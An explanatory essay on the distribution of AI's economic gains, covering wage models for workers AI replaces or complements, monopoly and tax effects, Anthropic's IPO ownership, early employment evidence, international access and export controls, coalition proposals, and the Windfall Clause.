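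## Owners and workers

Most people have no help to sell to a developer that controls advanced AI. AI affects them through their wages, the prices they pay, the tools they can use and any shares they own.

Income is what a person receives in a year, while wealth is what they own minus what they owe. Inequality in one can grow while inequality in the other shrinks. A founder who takes no salary gains wealth but no income when the company's shares double in value. If a cheap AI tool raises the pay of the least skilled workers at the same time, incomes become more equal while wealth becomes less equal.

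Access to AI can also change separately from wealth and income. A developer that gives a billion people a good free model makes access more equal even if a few shareholders become enormously rich. Project Glasswing created a large gap in access, though this may have had little immediate effect on anyone's income.

### Three kinds of worker

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models how better AI changes wages. It groups workers by their relation to AI rather than by skill. *Substitutable* workers, such as translators and customer-service staff, do tasks that AI can also do. *Complementary* workers, such as machine-learning engineers, build AI but are also useful in other industries. *Final-goods* workers, such as nurses and managers, neither compete with AI nor build it.

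An employer who can buy the same work from an AI won't pay a person more than the AI costs, so the pay of substitutable workers falls as AI gets cheaper. Complementary workers gain the most, because the AI industry and other employers compete to hire them. The pay of final-goods workers rises in line with the economy's total output.

In slightly simplified notation, the model has two industries:

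AI output = A × S₁^a × C₁^(1 − a)

Goods output = B × (S₂ + AI output)^s × C₂^c × F^f

S, C and F are the amounts of substitutable, complementary and final-goods labour. The number 1 marks labour that builds AI and 2 marks labour that makes goods. A and B measure how productive the two industries are, and the exponents s, c and f add up to 1. AI output and substitutable labour appear in the same bracket because each can replace the other.

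In the simplest case a is zero, so only complementary workers build AI. Each produces A units of AI, and competition lowers the price of a unit to a complementary worker's wage divided by A. A substitutable worker does the same work as one unit of AI and so earns the price of one unit. Complementary workers therefore earn A times as much as substitutable workers.

The number of workers of each kind doesn't affect this ratio while employers are still replacing people with AI. Retraining translators as engineers moves some of them into the better-paid group but doesn't narrow the gap between the groups.

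Suppose the three groups are equally large and equally important in making goods, and everyone earns $60,000 when A is 1, the point at which AI is first worth using. When A reaches 4, total output is 16% higher. Complementary workers then earn about $111,000, final-goods workers $70,000 and substitutable workers $28,000. The model measures wages by the goods they can buy, so these figures include any benefit from lower prices.

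The fall in pay can end if substitutable workers also help to build AI, for example by checking training data. In Jackson and Kanik's example, AI is first worth using when A is 2. The pay of substitutable workers stops falling when A reaches about 3.5, by which time employers have replaced all of them with AI in making goods. Their pay then grows with total output. If AI could also do their work in building AI, the gap between them and complementary workers would keep widening.

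### How monopoly changes the losses

A single AI developer restricts supply to keep the price of AI up, which slows the replacement of workers. Workers whom AI can replace lose less than they would under competition, because their pay is tied to that price. Workers whose skills complement AI gain less, because the developer hires fewer of them, and total output is lower.

The next table applies Jackson and Kanik's equations to one worker of each of these two kinds. It leaves out final-goods workers, as the paper does in its analysis of taxes. There are equal numbers of the two kinds, both are equally important in making goods, and only complementary workers build AI. Amounts are in thousands of dollars a year.

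| A | AI market | Substitutable worker | Complementary worker | Developer's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either | 60.0 | 60.0 | 0 | 120.0 |
| 4 | Competitive | 30.0 | 120.0 | 0 | 150.0 |
| 4 | Monopoly | 41.6 | 86.6 | 14.2 | 142.4 |
| 9 | Competitive | 20.0 | 180.0 | 0 | 200.0 |
| 9 | Monopoly | 32.2 | 111.7 | 35.3 | 179.2 |

When A is 4, the monopolist supplies less than half as much AI as a competitive industry would. This saves the substitutable worker $11,600 a year but costs the complementary worker $33,400.

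Monopoly looks worse once a government compensates the losers. Under competition, a 25% tax on the complementary worker's pay would bring the substitutable worker back to $60,000 and leave the complementary worker with $90,000. Under monopoly, bringing the substitutable worker back to $60,000 would leave the complementary worker with $68,200 if the government did not tax the developer's profit, or $75,300 if it took half of it. Jackson and Kanik find the same ranking in their simulations. Capping the price of AI at its competitive level would restore the larger total.

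The tax rate depends on what the government wants to achieve. Under competition, keeping the substitutable worker at $60,000 requires a rate that peaks at 25% when A is 4 and falls to 22% when A is 9, because the complementary worker's pay grows faster than the substitutable worker's falls. Making the two equally well off requires a rate that keeps rising, from 37.5% when A is 4 to 44% when A is 9.

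### When a tax on monopoly profit is enough

In the table, the monopolist's profit ($14,200) is smaller than the substitutable worker's loss ($18,400) when A is 4, but larger when A is 9 ($35,300 against a loss of $27,800). In Jackson and Kanik's simulation, which uses the same assumptions, the two are equal when A is about 5.9. Above that value, the government could compensate substitutable workers by taxing profit alone, while below it complementary workers would have to pay part of the cost.

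Profit starts small because it equals the developer's margin times the amount of AI it sells, and both begin at zero. When A rises from 1 to 1.1, the substitutable worker loses about $1,400 a year and the developer earns about $70. Doubling the improvement in AI, so that A reaches 1.2, roughly doubles the loss to about $2,700 but almost quadruples the profit to about $250.

The figure of 5.9 means that one person building AI can supply as much work as 5.9 substitutable workers. It is not a forecast, and it would change if the groups differed in size or importance. The model assumes that displaced workers immediately find other jobs and that nobody works less because of taxes. It leaves out new occupations that AI might create and the possibility that monopoly profits would pay for faster invention.

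The model also omits the fixed cost of training, so all of the developer's profit is rent. A profit tax would raise little from a real developer that reports a loss, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026.

Jackson and Kanik suggest extending the tax on complementary workers to the owners of other scarce inputs to AI, such as computing infrastructure, energy and land. Those owners may matter more than the engineers, since Anthropic spent more than half of its third-quarter revenue on computing and infrastructure.

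### How ownership makes a gain last

A worker whose skills are suddenly in demand earns more only while the demand lasts. A shareholder can collect many years of expected profit at once by selling, because the share price reflects what investors expect the company to earn. If investors expect a company to earn $10 a share every year and want a 10% return, they will pay $100 a share. Someone who bought at $5, before anyone expected these profits, now has 20 times their money. A newcomer who buys at $100 gets an ordinary 10% a year. If both reinvest everything, after 50 years the early buyer will still have 20 times as much for each dollar they originally invested.

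AI could also raise the return on wealth. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites a model by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo in which automation raises this return while wages at the bottom stagnate. People with no savings gain nothing from a higher return, while a fortune of $1 million grows to $5.7 million in 30 years at 6% a year, compared with $3.2 million at 4%.

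Anthropic's stock market listing on November 19, 2026 shows who owned one leading developer. According to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Amazon's and Google's stakes were together worth about $316 billion the next day, and the seven founders' stakes were worth about $142 billion, or $20 billion each. The company was worth around $1.1 trillion, so Amazon and Google held about 29% of it and the founders about 13%. Each founder had also sold about $280 million of shares. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, but the pledges are not legally binding. They also keep 50.1% of the votes, so the listing gave the public a share of the profits but little control.

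As a group, employees had gained even more than the founders. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and other awards covering over 1.1 billion shares. At the offer price of $83, these holdings were worth about $235 billion. An employee with 10,000 options at the average price could pay $29,100 for shares worth $830,000. Outside estimates suggest that nearly all of the company's roughly 5,300 employees became millionaires on paper, and that about 600 early employees passed $100 million. These estimates rely on a model of how the holdings were divided among employees, so they are less certain than the totals in the company's filing.

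Most people could not have bought Anthropic's shares directly before the listing. American rules have long limited most private share sales to institutions and individuals with high incomes or substantial wealth. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the venture firm Lightspeed led an investment in March 2025 that valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. Twenty months later the company was worth about 18 times as much, although the gain per share was smaller because it had issued new shares. Another investor, Iconiq, had invested more than $6 billion since 2025 and held a stake worth over $26 billion.

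Members of the public who bought when trading opened paid $111.50 a share. By the next afternoon the price was about $85, a loss of 24%. By December 4 it had recovered to around $120, a gain of about 8% on what they had paid.

Early investors can reply that they took a much larger risk. Anthropic might have failed, and reports on its listing leave out the investors who lost money on other AI companies. The limits on private sales also protect people from risking their savings on companies that disclose little. But the same limits keep people out of the best investments, and developers now reach enormous values before they go public.

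### Labour's share of income

The share of American business output that goes to workers as pay fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the previous year, output per hour rose by 2.4% and hourly pay by 0.7% after inflation.

Most of the decline in workers' share happened before generative AI. Workers received 63.9% in early 2000, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026). Since 2010 their share has mostly been between 54% and 57%, as a chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows. At least three fifths of the fall since 2000 had therefore happened about a decade before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Economists disagree about how much automation, workers' weaker bargaining power and changes in how businesses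 record income each contributed to the long decline, according to *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (International Business Times, 2026).

The share fell by one percentage point between the first and third quarters of 2026, while AI companies were growing very quickly. Crosby also reports that corporate profits rose by 9% in the second quarter. This timing would fit a shift of income towards AI's owners, but the national figures do not separate AI profits from other profits, and two quarters are too short to establish a trend.

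### Jobs and wages so far

The strongest evidence that AI has affected employment concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other occupations.

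The researchers revised the study in August 2026, and *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026) gives the new results. By a simpler measure, the employment gap between young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI and those in less exposed jobs had grown from 15% to 19% in about a year. With a 19% gap, if the number of young people in less exposed jobs had risen from 100 to 110, the number in the most exposed jobs would have fallen from 100 to about 89. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no widespread job losses.

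Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and in those that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures. Employment of experienced workers grew in occupations that depend more on knowledge gained through practice.

The study does not prove that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and allow for higher interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of it appeared before AI was widely used. National surveys also show a smaller gap than the payroll data.

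Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found a similar pattern in movements in and out of unemployment. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations did not lose their jobs faster than others, but they took longer to find new ones.

Other studies have found no effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026) found in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* that unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 had not jumped compared with earlier summers, or risen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they also counted people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed. They also compared occupations by exposure to AI and by availability of remote work, and found some evidence that unemployment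 was higher where remote work was available. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, covered in EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), likewise found no clear link between AI use and employment.

These findings are compatible with young people moving out of exposed occupations. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop, employment in programming falls but unemployment does not rise.

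Surveys of workers have a different limitation, because people who weren't hired are unlikely to know if AI was the reason. When YouGov asked 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026 whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023, about 3% said yes. About 9% credited AI with a promotion, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026).

The evidence on wages gives less support to Jackson and Kanik's model. They predict that pay adjusts while everyone stays employed, but the payroll data show little change in base pay and fewer young people hired. Employers may find it easier to leave a post empty than to cut a salary. Freelancers have no salary to protect them. Marciniak cites a study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, which found that freelancers in exposed occupations lost both work and income after the release of ChatGPT and the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney.

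Forecasts go much further than this evidence. In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate roughly half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, a deadline still more than three years away. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worried that 2026 graduates might face their highest unemployment in years, but according to Fairlie and Wu's figures, this did not happen that summer. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far. He said the country should prepare for serious disruption in the short term but did not predict mass unemployment, as Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports.

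### How workers could share the gains

AI tools can help the least skilled workers most. Marciniak describes an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which 453 professionals did writing tasks. Those with ChatGPT finished in 40% less time and produced work that evaluators rated 18% better, and the weakest writers improved the most. In a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant increased the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced agents improved the most, and the most skilled improved only slightly.

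Neither study shows that the gains go to workers. If an agent solves 15% more problems, the employer can raise pay, serve more customers or do the same work with 13% fewer agents. Agents are more likely to get a raise if rival employers want to hire them. But the tool can also weaken their bargaining position by letting newcomers do the job almost as well as veterans.

Competition among developers could spread the gains more widely. Barr described a future where AI becomes a cheap commodity, much as the internet did, and small businesses can afford skills that only large firms could buy before. IANS's *US* (2026) reports his view that competition has kept access fairly broad so far. But in Jackson and Kanik's model, competition also further lowers the pay of workers AI can replace. In their example, these workers earn $30,000 instead of $41,600, even after accounting for cheaper goods. Cheap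 AI would help them if it created new jobs for them or if a government shared the gains, while a nurse or a shop owner could benefit without either.

Workers can also gain as owners. Pension funds and index funds hold shares in Amazon and Google, so many savers indirectly owned a little of Anthropic before it listed. The same funds can now hold Anthropic shares directly. Owning shares through funds spreads the gains to far more people than the founders and early investors, but in proportion to what each person has saved. If a fund has 2% of its money in an AI company whose shares double, a saver with $100,000 in the fund gains $2,000. At a return of 4% a year, the worker in the example who lost $30,000 of annual pay would need $750,000 in savings to replace it.

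## Other countries: exclusion and offers of a share

A government can tax a domestic AI developer to compensate its workers, but it has little power over a foreign one. Most countries have no frontier developer, so their workers may have to compete with AI while the profits go abroad. In Athey and Scott Morton's model of a foreign monopolist, the importing country can end up poorer. Countries without a frontier developer can bargain for better terms if they own something the developers need. Otherwise they depend on what the leading countries choose to offer.

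### The White House and the "great divergence"

The Great Divergence is historians' term for the period when industrialising countries pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, asks whether AI will cause a second one. It compares how countries are doing now and makes no forecast. Because it sets AGI aside, it does not cover the runaway growth in Sytsma's and Davidson's models.

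Some figures show a large American lead in AI. Private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, which came second. In May 2025 the United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the data behind this estimate cover only 10% to 20% of the global total.

Other figures show a smaller gap. China's government spent an estimated $56 billion on AI in 2025, which the private figures leave out. Seven countries had a model among the best 200, and the last of them, Israel, was only 11 months behind the United States. Middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, but low-income countries for less than 1%, partly because they lack electricity.

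None of this shows that AI is already making incomes diverge. The council reports that members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, grew by an average of 2.5% between late 2022 and late 2025, compared with 1.1% for the G7 group of rich countries. But the partnership began in December 2025, so it can't have caused that growth.

The size of any future divergence depends on how much AI adds to output. The council collects ten-year estimates for the United States that range from about 1% to 45%. If AI raised American income by that much and another country gained nothing, that country would fall 1% further behind at the low end of the range and 31% at the high end.

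The council treats a possible divergence mainly as a race for the United States to win. It describes the Trump administration as "laying the groundwork for American AI dominance", partly through technology exports. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the White House's April economic report, uses the phrase "global supremacy" instead.

### How success in one country can harm others

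In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht considers the same race from the position of the 193 countries he counts as having no frontier developer. He argues that the better AI works for its makers, the more it threatens these countries. He assumes that AI keeps improving quickly and that American developers collect most of the gains.

Unlike foreign workers, American workers have some protection in this scenario because they can vote for politicians who promise to tax developers or limit automation. AI may also harm foreign workers even if nobody in their country uses it, since criminals can attack them with it and rival exporters can use it to cut costs.

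The licensing example shows when such a country loses overall. Suppose the three firms with the AI are American and the fourth, which has none, is foreign. The fourth firm's annual profit falls from $16 million to $1 million, but the price of the product also falls by $3, which benefits customers everywhere. The foreign country gains overall only if its own customers buy more than about 30% of the product. The country most at risk is therefore one that mainly exports goods that AI lets other countries make more cheaply.

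Leicht expects people on the "periphery" to live better than they do today, while their countries lose the wealth and military strength that give them influence. Tom Reed, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, objected that Europeans would simply get better and cheaper American products. Leicht agreed that the economic effects would not be catastrophic in the near term, but said he worried more about the loss of relative power.

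He also accepts that a lag of a few months often matters little. If a manufacturer needs 24 months to bring a new material to market, a rival that discovers it a few months later is still close behind. A short lag matters more in cyber defence or financial trading, where one AI competes directly with another, and it would matter more everywhere if AI sped up manufacturing.

A country that fears dependence may try to protect its own AI companies from American competition. Leicht thinks this would backfire, because firms forced to use worse AI would make worse or more expensive products. The government would then have to protect those firms too, and then their customers. Taiwan and South Korea once protected their industries and later returned successfully to world markets, but they were growing faster than the countries they had to catch up with. Leicht doubts that ageing European economies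 could do the same.

### What other countries can bargain with

The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan have some of the strongest bargaining positions. Makers of AI chips need South Korean memory, Taiwanese factories, and lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML to print circuits onto silicon. If ASML stopped selling machines, those already installed would keep working, so a threat to stop sales is strongest when chipmakers want to expand quickly. If they plan to double their output in a year, half of the new total depends on new machines, compared with only about 9% if they plan to grow by 10%.

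Other countries have assets that developers may need later. Germany, Italy and Japan have skilled manufacturers who could build robots, and India has a large biotechnology industry. Leicht also mentions clinical trials, because someone still has to test an AI-designed drug on people and build a plant to make it.

AI may weaken these positions. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, expects AI to design more effective drugs and wants regulators to prepare to accept simulations in place of some experiments. More effective drugs can be tested on fewer patients, since a trial needs about a quarter as many to detect an effect twice as large. A country that offered patients in return for access would then have less to offer. Leicht agrees that no such advantage is permanent, but says it gives the country that has it resources to invest in the next one.

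Countries without a specialised industry may still be able to offer land, electricity and permission to build. Leicht proposes that a host country help an American developer build a data centre quickly, in exchange for the developer's promise to sell its models there on the same terms as in the United States. He estimates that a large data centre normally takes 18 to 24 months to build, so a country that could provide a gigawatt of capacity in one to two years would have an attractive offer.

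Building their own frontier model would give these countries a better outside option. Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, ideally shared by the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. That is about $125 billion a year, or just over a third of a percent of their combined output. He doesn't expect them to try, although they could afford it.

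The United States could also obstruct the project. Leicht guesses that the project would need around 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and, at the start, American coding tools. Washington could block both, and it could also retaliate with tariffs or by sharing less intelligence. The partners could threaten to withhold lithography machines and memory in return, but each would be tempted to leave and make its own deal with the United States. Leicht thinks that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the project's cost.

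Many poorer countries have none of these assets. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, suggest that India could instead use its market, which is OpenAI's second largest. A small country would have to join with others to have similar influence.

### Shared benefits as a strategic offer

A leading country may have its own reasons to share. In work for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Clare and colleagues identify three motives for international benefit sharing: speeding up growth in poorer countries, helping countries develop their own AI, and advancing the leading states' foreign policy.

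What is worth sharing depends on the reason for sharing. Chips, data and training help recipients build their own systems, but they also spread dangerous capabilities and may slow progress at the frontier. Access to finished models is easier to provide, for example through lower prices in poorer countries, but leaves recipients dependent on the supplier. Money lets recipients choose what to buy. A global fund could own shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends, but recipients would then have no part in developing the technology.

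Clare and colleagues also consider whether markets will spread the benefits without such programmes. Prices have fallen rapidly, and people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models. But a free model is of little use to someone without electricity, which helps explain why low-income countries hardly use AI. Spending on power and internet connections might help them more than cheaper access to AI.

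Supporters of *strategic benefit sharing* want the US government to offer other states a share of the benefits of advanced AI in exchange for commitments. These states could join a coalition whose members regulate AI safety at home and keep dangerous models from spreading. In return they might receive money, security guarantees or supervised access to advanced models. Supporters usually cite the Marshall Plan, through which the United States helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War. It revived the recipients' economies and gave the United States stronger allies and new customers.

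The offer could also go to rivals. A competing state might agree to stop its most dangerous AI development and not to steal American models in exchange for AI tools for defence. If the agreement secured the American lead, developers could slow down and do more safety work.

A state giving up a frontier programme would probably want more than money or tools. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement to slow AI development that makes it permanently second. He wants a deal that binds both countries, and he wants the United States to be ready to threaten China with trade restrictions to get it. Sharing power, such as by giving a rival a veto over the most dangerous projects, might also persuade it, but would limit what the United States could do with its lead.

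The order of the steps matters because a rival has good reason to doubt promises from a country that may soon stop needing its cooperation. China could pause a programme without dismantling it, receive the first benefits, and only then make concessions that are harder to reverse. If the United States broke its promise early, China would lose some months of progress but could restart the programme.

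Paying countries to end frontier AI programmes can also encourage others to start them. Suppose the United States offers $10 billion to any country that ends a frontier programme and nothing to countries that never had one. A government could then spend $4 billion setting up a convincing programme, collect the $10 billion for ending it, and gain $6 billion. Rewarding every state that follows the safety rules would avoid this problem but would cost more.

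### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente" strategy that combines rewards with superior force. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, keep chips from its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries that supported its strategy. Eventually, its last opponents would do better to give up the contest and accept the benefits.

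In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he keeps the main idea and adds detail. He wants coalition members to share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. Members would adopt compatible safety rules, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. They could also approve new medicines jointly, so that AI-designed drugs reached patients sooner. The coalition would start with democracies and admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

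Amodei believes the stakes justify this pressure. He compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that democracies need enough AI to deter aggression, but finds Amodei's case for the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter, and how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming lead.

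A coalition might also make everyone less safe. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American interests, because nobody knows how to control AGI and whoever wins the race could lose control of it. Amodei also takes this risk seriously, so his coalition would coordinate safety testing. Coordinated testing is a weaker answer for countries outside the coalition, which have a reason to race and to ignore its safety rules if they expect it to dominate them.

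### What the United States offers in practice

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the closest American policy to a worldwide conditional offer, never fully took effect. It would have given countries access to the best American models and large numbers of chips if they accepted security safeguards, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

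The administration has preferred to promote exports and make separate deals. A July 2025 executive order invited companies to propose complete packages of American chips, models and applications, which the government would help finance and sell abroad. Pax Silica now has about two dozen members. By August 2026, the State Department had prepared a letter telling 35 countries to choose between the American coalition and China's rival framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026).

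This resembles Amodei's plan to put countries outside the coalition at a disadvantage, but the conditions for joining differ. Pax Silica includes Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Kazakhstan, none of which is a democracy. They can supply money, energy or minerals, which seem to matter more for membership than safeguards against repression.

The treatment of China has also changed more than once. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, and began to judge applications individually. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include enough supply for American buyers, independent testing in the United States and checks on customers. In May the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) reminded exporters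 that supplying advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, or to their subsidiaries, required a licence wherever those companies operated.

Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on November 19 restricts this. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 of these chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work between sites.

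The rule affects friendly countries too. Companies now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials fear the chips will end up in China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, so an American cloud company can build a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. This may reduce smuggling, but it also keeps more of the data centre's income with American companies.

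BIS (2026) says the rule stops customers from getting around existing controls and that the government still wants the world to adopt American technology. This means the five countries can use American computing fairly freely but find it harder to own. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which leaves these countries without the general route to access that the earlier rule set out.

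### What recipients gave in return

The table shows what four recipients offered. The figures for the UAE and the European Union come from the Council of Economic Advisers, and the other two entries follow Leicht's account.

| Recipient | What it offered | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States, partly in AI | Data centres with OpenAI and Nvidia, using American chips |
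| European Union | Purchases of $40 billion of American AI chips | A wider trade agreement |
| Britain | Data-centre projects and technology cooperation | A dispute over food standards, and OpenAI's withdrawal from its part |
| Norway | A data-centre site | OpenAI partly withdrew, and Microsoft took over |

The sums pay for more than AI. The UAE will own the assets it buys in the United States and can expect a return on them, although the American government could freeze them. Europe needs chips anyway. At an illustrative price of $40,000 each, $40 billion would buy a million chips, a third of the number Leicht thinks a frontier project would need.

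None of the data-centre deals that Leicht discusses guarantees access to frontier models. He thinks the UAE was in no position to ask for such a guarantee, because persuading Washington to allow the chip exports was already difficult. The Norwegian negotiations took place before governments worried much about losing access.

Governments can bring unrelated demands into technology deals, as American negotiators did in December 2025 when they raised food standards in talks with Britain. Leicht therefore prefers contracts with developers to deals between governments, because developers would lose money if Washington cut off their foreign customers and would lobby against it. But OpenAI pulled out in Britain, giving energy prices and copyright rules as its reasons. That case and the Norwegian one show that developers can also change their plans, so a host would need a contract with penalties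 for withdrawal.

### A supplier that can cut off access

On June 12, 2026, the day after Amodei published his plan for a coalition, the US government ordered his company, Anthropic, to stop foreigners from using its newest models. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) draws attention to the timing. The order made no exception for allies, so a democracy that had joined such a coalition the day before would still have lost access to Claude Fable 5.

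Leicht thinks this episode is weak evidence about unequal access, since Americans lost the model too. But a developer able to check nationality could have kept serving its American customers, and American organisations were the first to regain Claude Mythos 5. Reed also mentioned a report in Wired that officials had objected to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that they believed had links to China. If the report is right, even a company in an allied country can lose access because of its business partners.

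Hosting a data centre would make a cut-off more expensive for the United States, but perhaps not expensive enough to prevent one. Suppose a developer earns $5 billion a year from computing in the host country, while the host's businesses would lose $20 billion a year without the developer's models. Each side can hurt the other, but the host has more to lose. Moreover, American officials decide on export controls, while the developer bears much of the cost.

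Owning the chips does not remove this dependence. Under the November rule, an operator abroad may need a new American licence if it starts providing Chinese companies with more than the permitted amount of computing, even if it imported its chips for another purpose. A host with its own chips could fall back on an open-weight model, but that might not be enough for cyber defence, because attackers could have a better model.

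### Spreading dangerous capabilities

The more freely a country can use an AI, the harder it is for the supplier to prevent misuse. Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s, shared civilian nuclear technology and may have helped some recipients towards nuclear weapons. A state that received a copy of a frontier model could remove the safeguards or let criminals steal the model.

A supplier can reduce this danger by sharing narrower or older models, monitoring their use, and keeping the power to switch them off. It could offer a model that designs medicines but contains little information about weapons, or one a generation behind the best. But monitoring and an off switch make the recipient's access less secure, so no arrangement can fully satisfy both a country that wants access nobody can revoke and a supplier that wants to be able to stop misuse.

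Defensive uses allow the best compromise. If a supplier uses its model to repair flaws in another country's power grid, the repairs remain after access ends, and the country never needs a copy of the model. Clare and colleagues also expect defensive applications to carry fewer risks than other kinds of sharing. Leicht suggests that governments agree on security standards for wider access, and that any company meeting them should qualify. Recipients would then know what they had to do, though he expects Washington to write the standards and include limits on ties with China.

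### Benefits without a vote

Amodei says that each member of his coalition would keep full authority over its own affairs. But his proposal gives members no binding say over the many decisions made in other countries that would affect them, such as how powerful a model an American developer builds or whether it releases one. Selling models cheaply or sending poorer countries money would not give the recipients a binding say either.

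Wiaterek and Snoeij doubt that benefits reliably reach recipients who have little power. Poorer countries have supplied genetic resources for medical research, but despite international agreements they have usually not received a fair share of the resulting products, such as those for pandemics. The United Nations has called for space exploration to benefit all humankind, but most poorer countries still have little space technology of their own. Critics chose both cases, and neither involved a single rich supplier with a strategic reason to pay.

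Under the Marshall Plan, the United States supplied the aid and made the final decision on how to divide it, but European governments formed an organisation that recommended how much each country should get. Members of an AI coalition could similarly divide a fixed amount of computing power among themselves. This would prevent the United States from using a country's share to reward or punish it, but the United States would still control the models.

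Other governments would have a stronger say if they could also add their own tests to those a model must pass before release, or vote on whether to deploy the most dangerous systems. The best argument against this is that twenty governments may not agree quickly enough to respond to a flood of cyberattacks. That is a reason to let one country act first in an emergency and have the others review the decision afterwards, but a weaker reason to exclude them from decisions that take months, such as whether to train a much more powerful model. A government has the best chance of getting such a vote while developers still need its chips, factories or electricity.

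## Rules for sharing the gains

A promise to share money, like a vote, is easiest to get early. Suppose a young company has a 1% chance of earning $100 billion a year in profit and otherwise earns nothing. Promising to give away a tenth of its profits would cost it $100 million a year on average. If the profits arrive, keeping the promise would cost $10 billion a year. The company could then spend heavily to escape it, so an early promise helps only if somebody can still enforce it later.

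### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of any "windfall", meaning profits so large that a company could earn them only through a fundamental breakthrough in AI. The donation rates work like income tax brackets, with each bracket defined by the company's profit as a share of world output.

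| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit.

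O'Keefe and colleagues then assumed that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching this point and paying the same amount every year afterwards. Discounting future payments at about 10% a year, they valued the promise at about $650 million. They noted that this was only about 60% more than the largest corporate donor, Gilead Sciences, gave in 2015. This comparison overstates the promise's relative cost, because Gilead's donations covered one year, while the $650 million covers all future years and is equivalent to about $65 million a year. If the company waited to sign until a year before the windfall, the same promise would cost it about $4.9 trillion.

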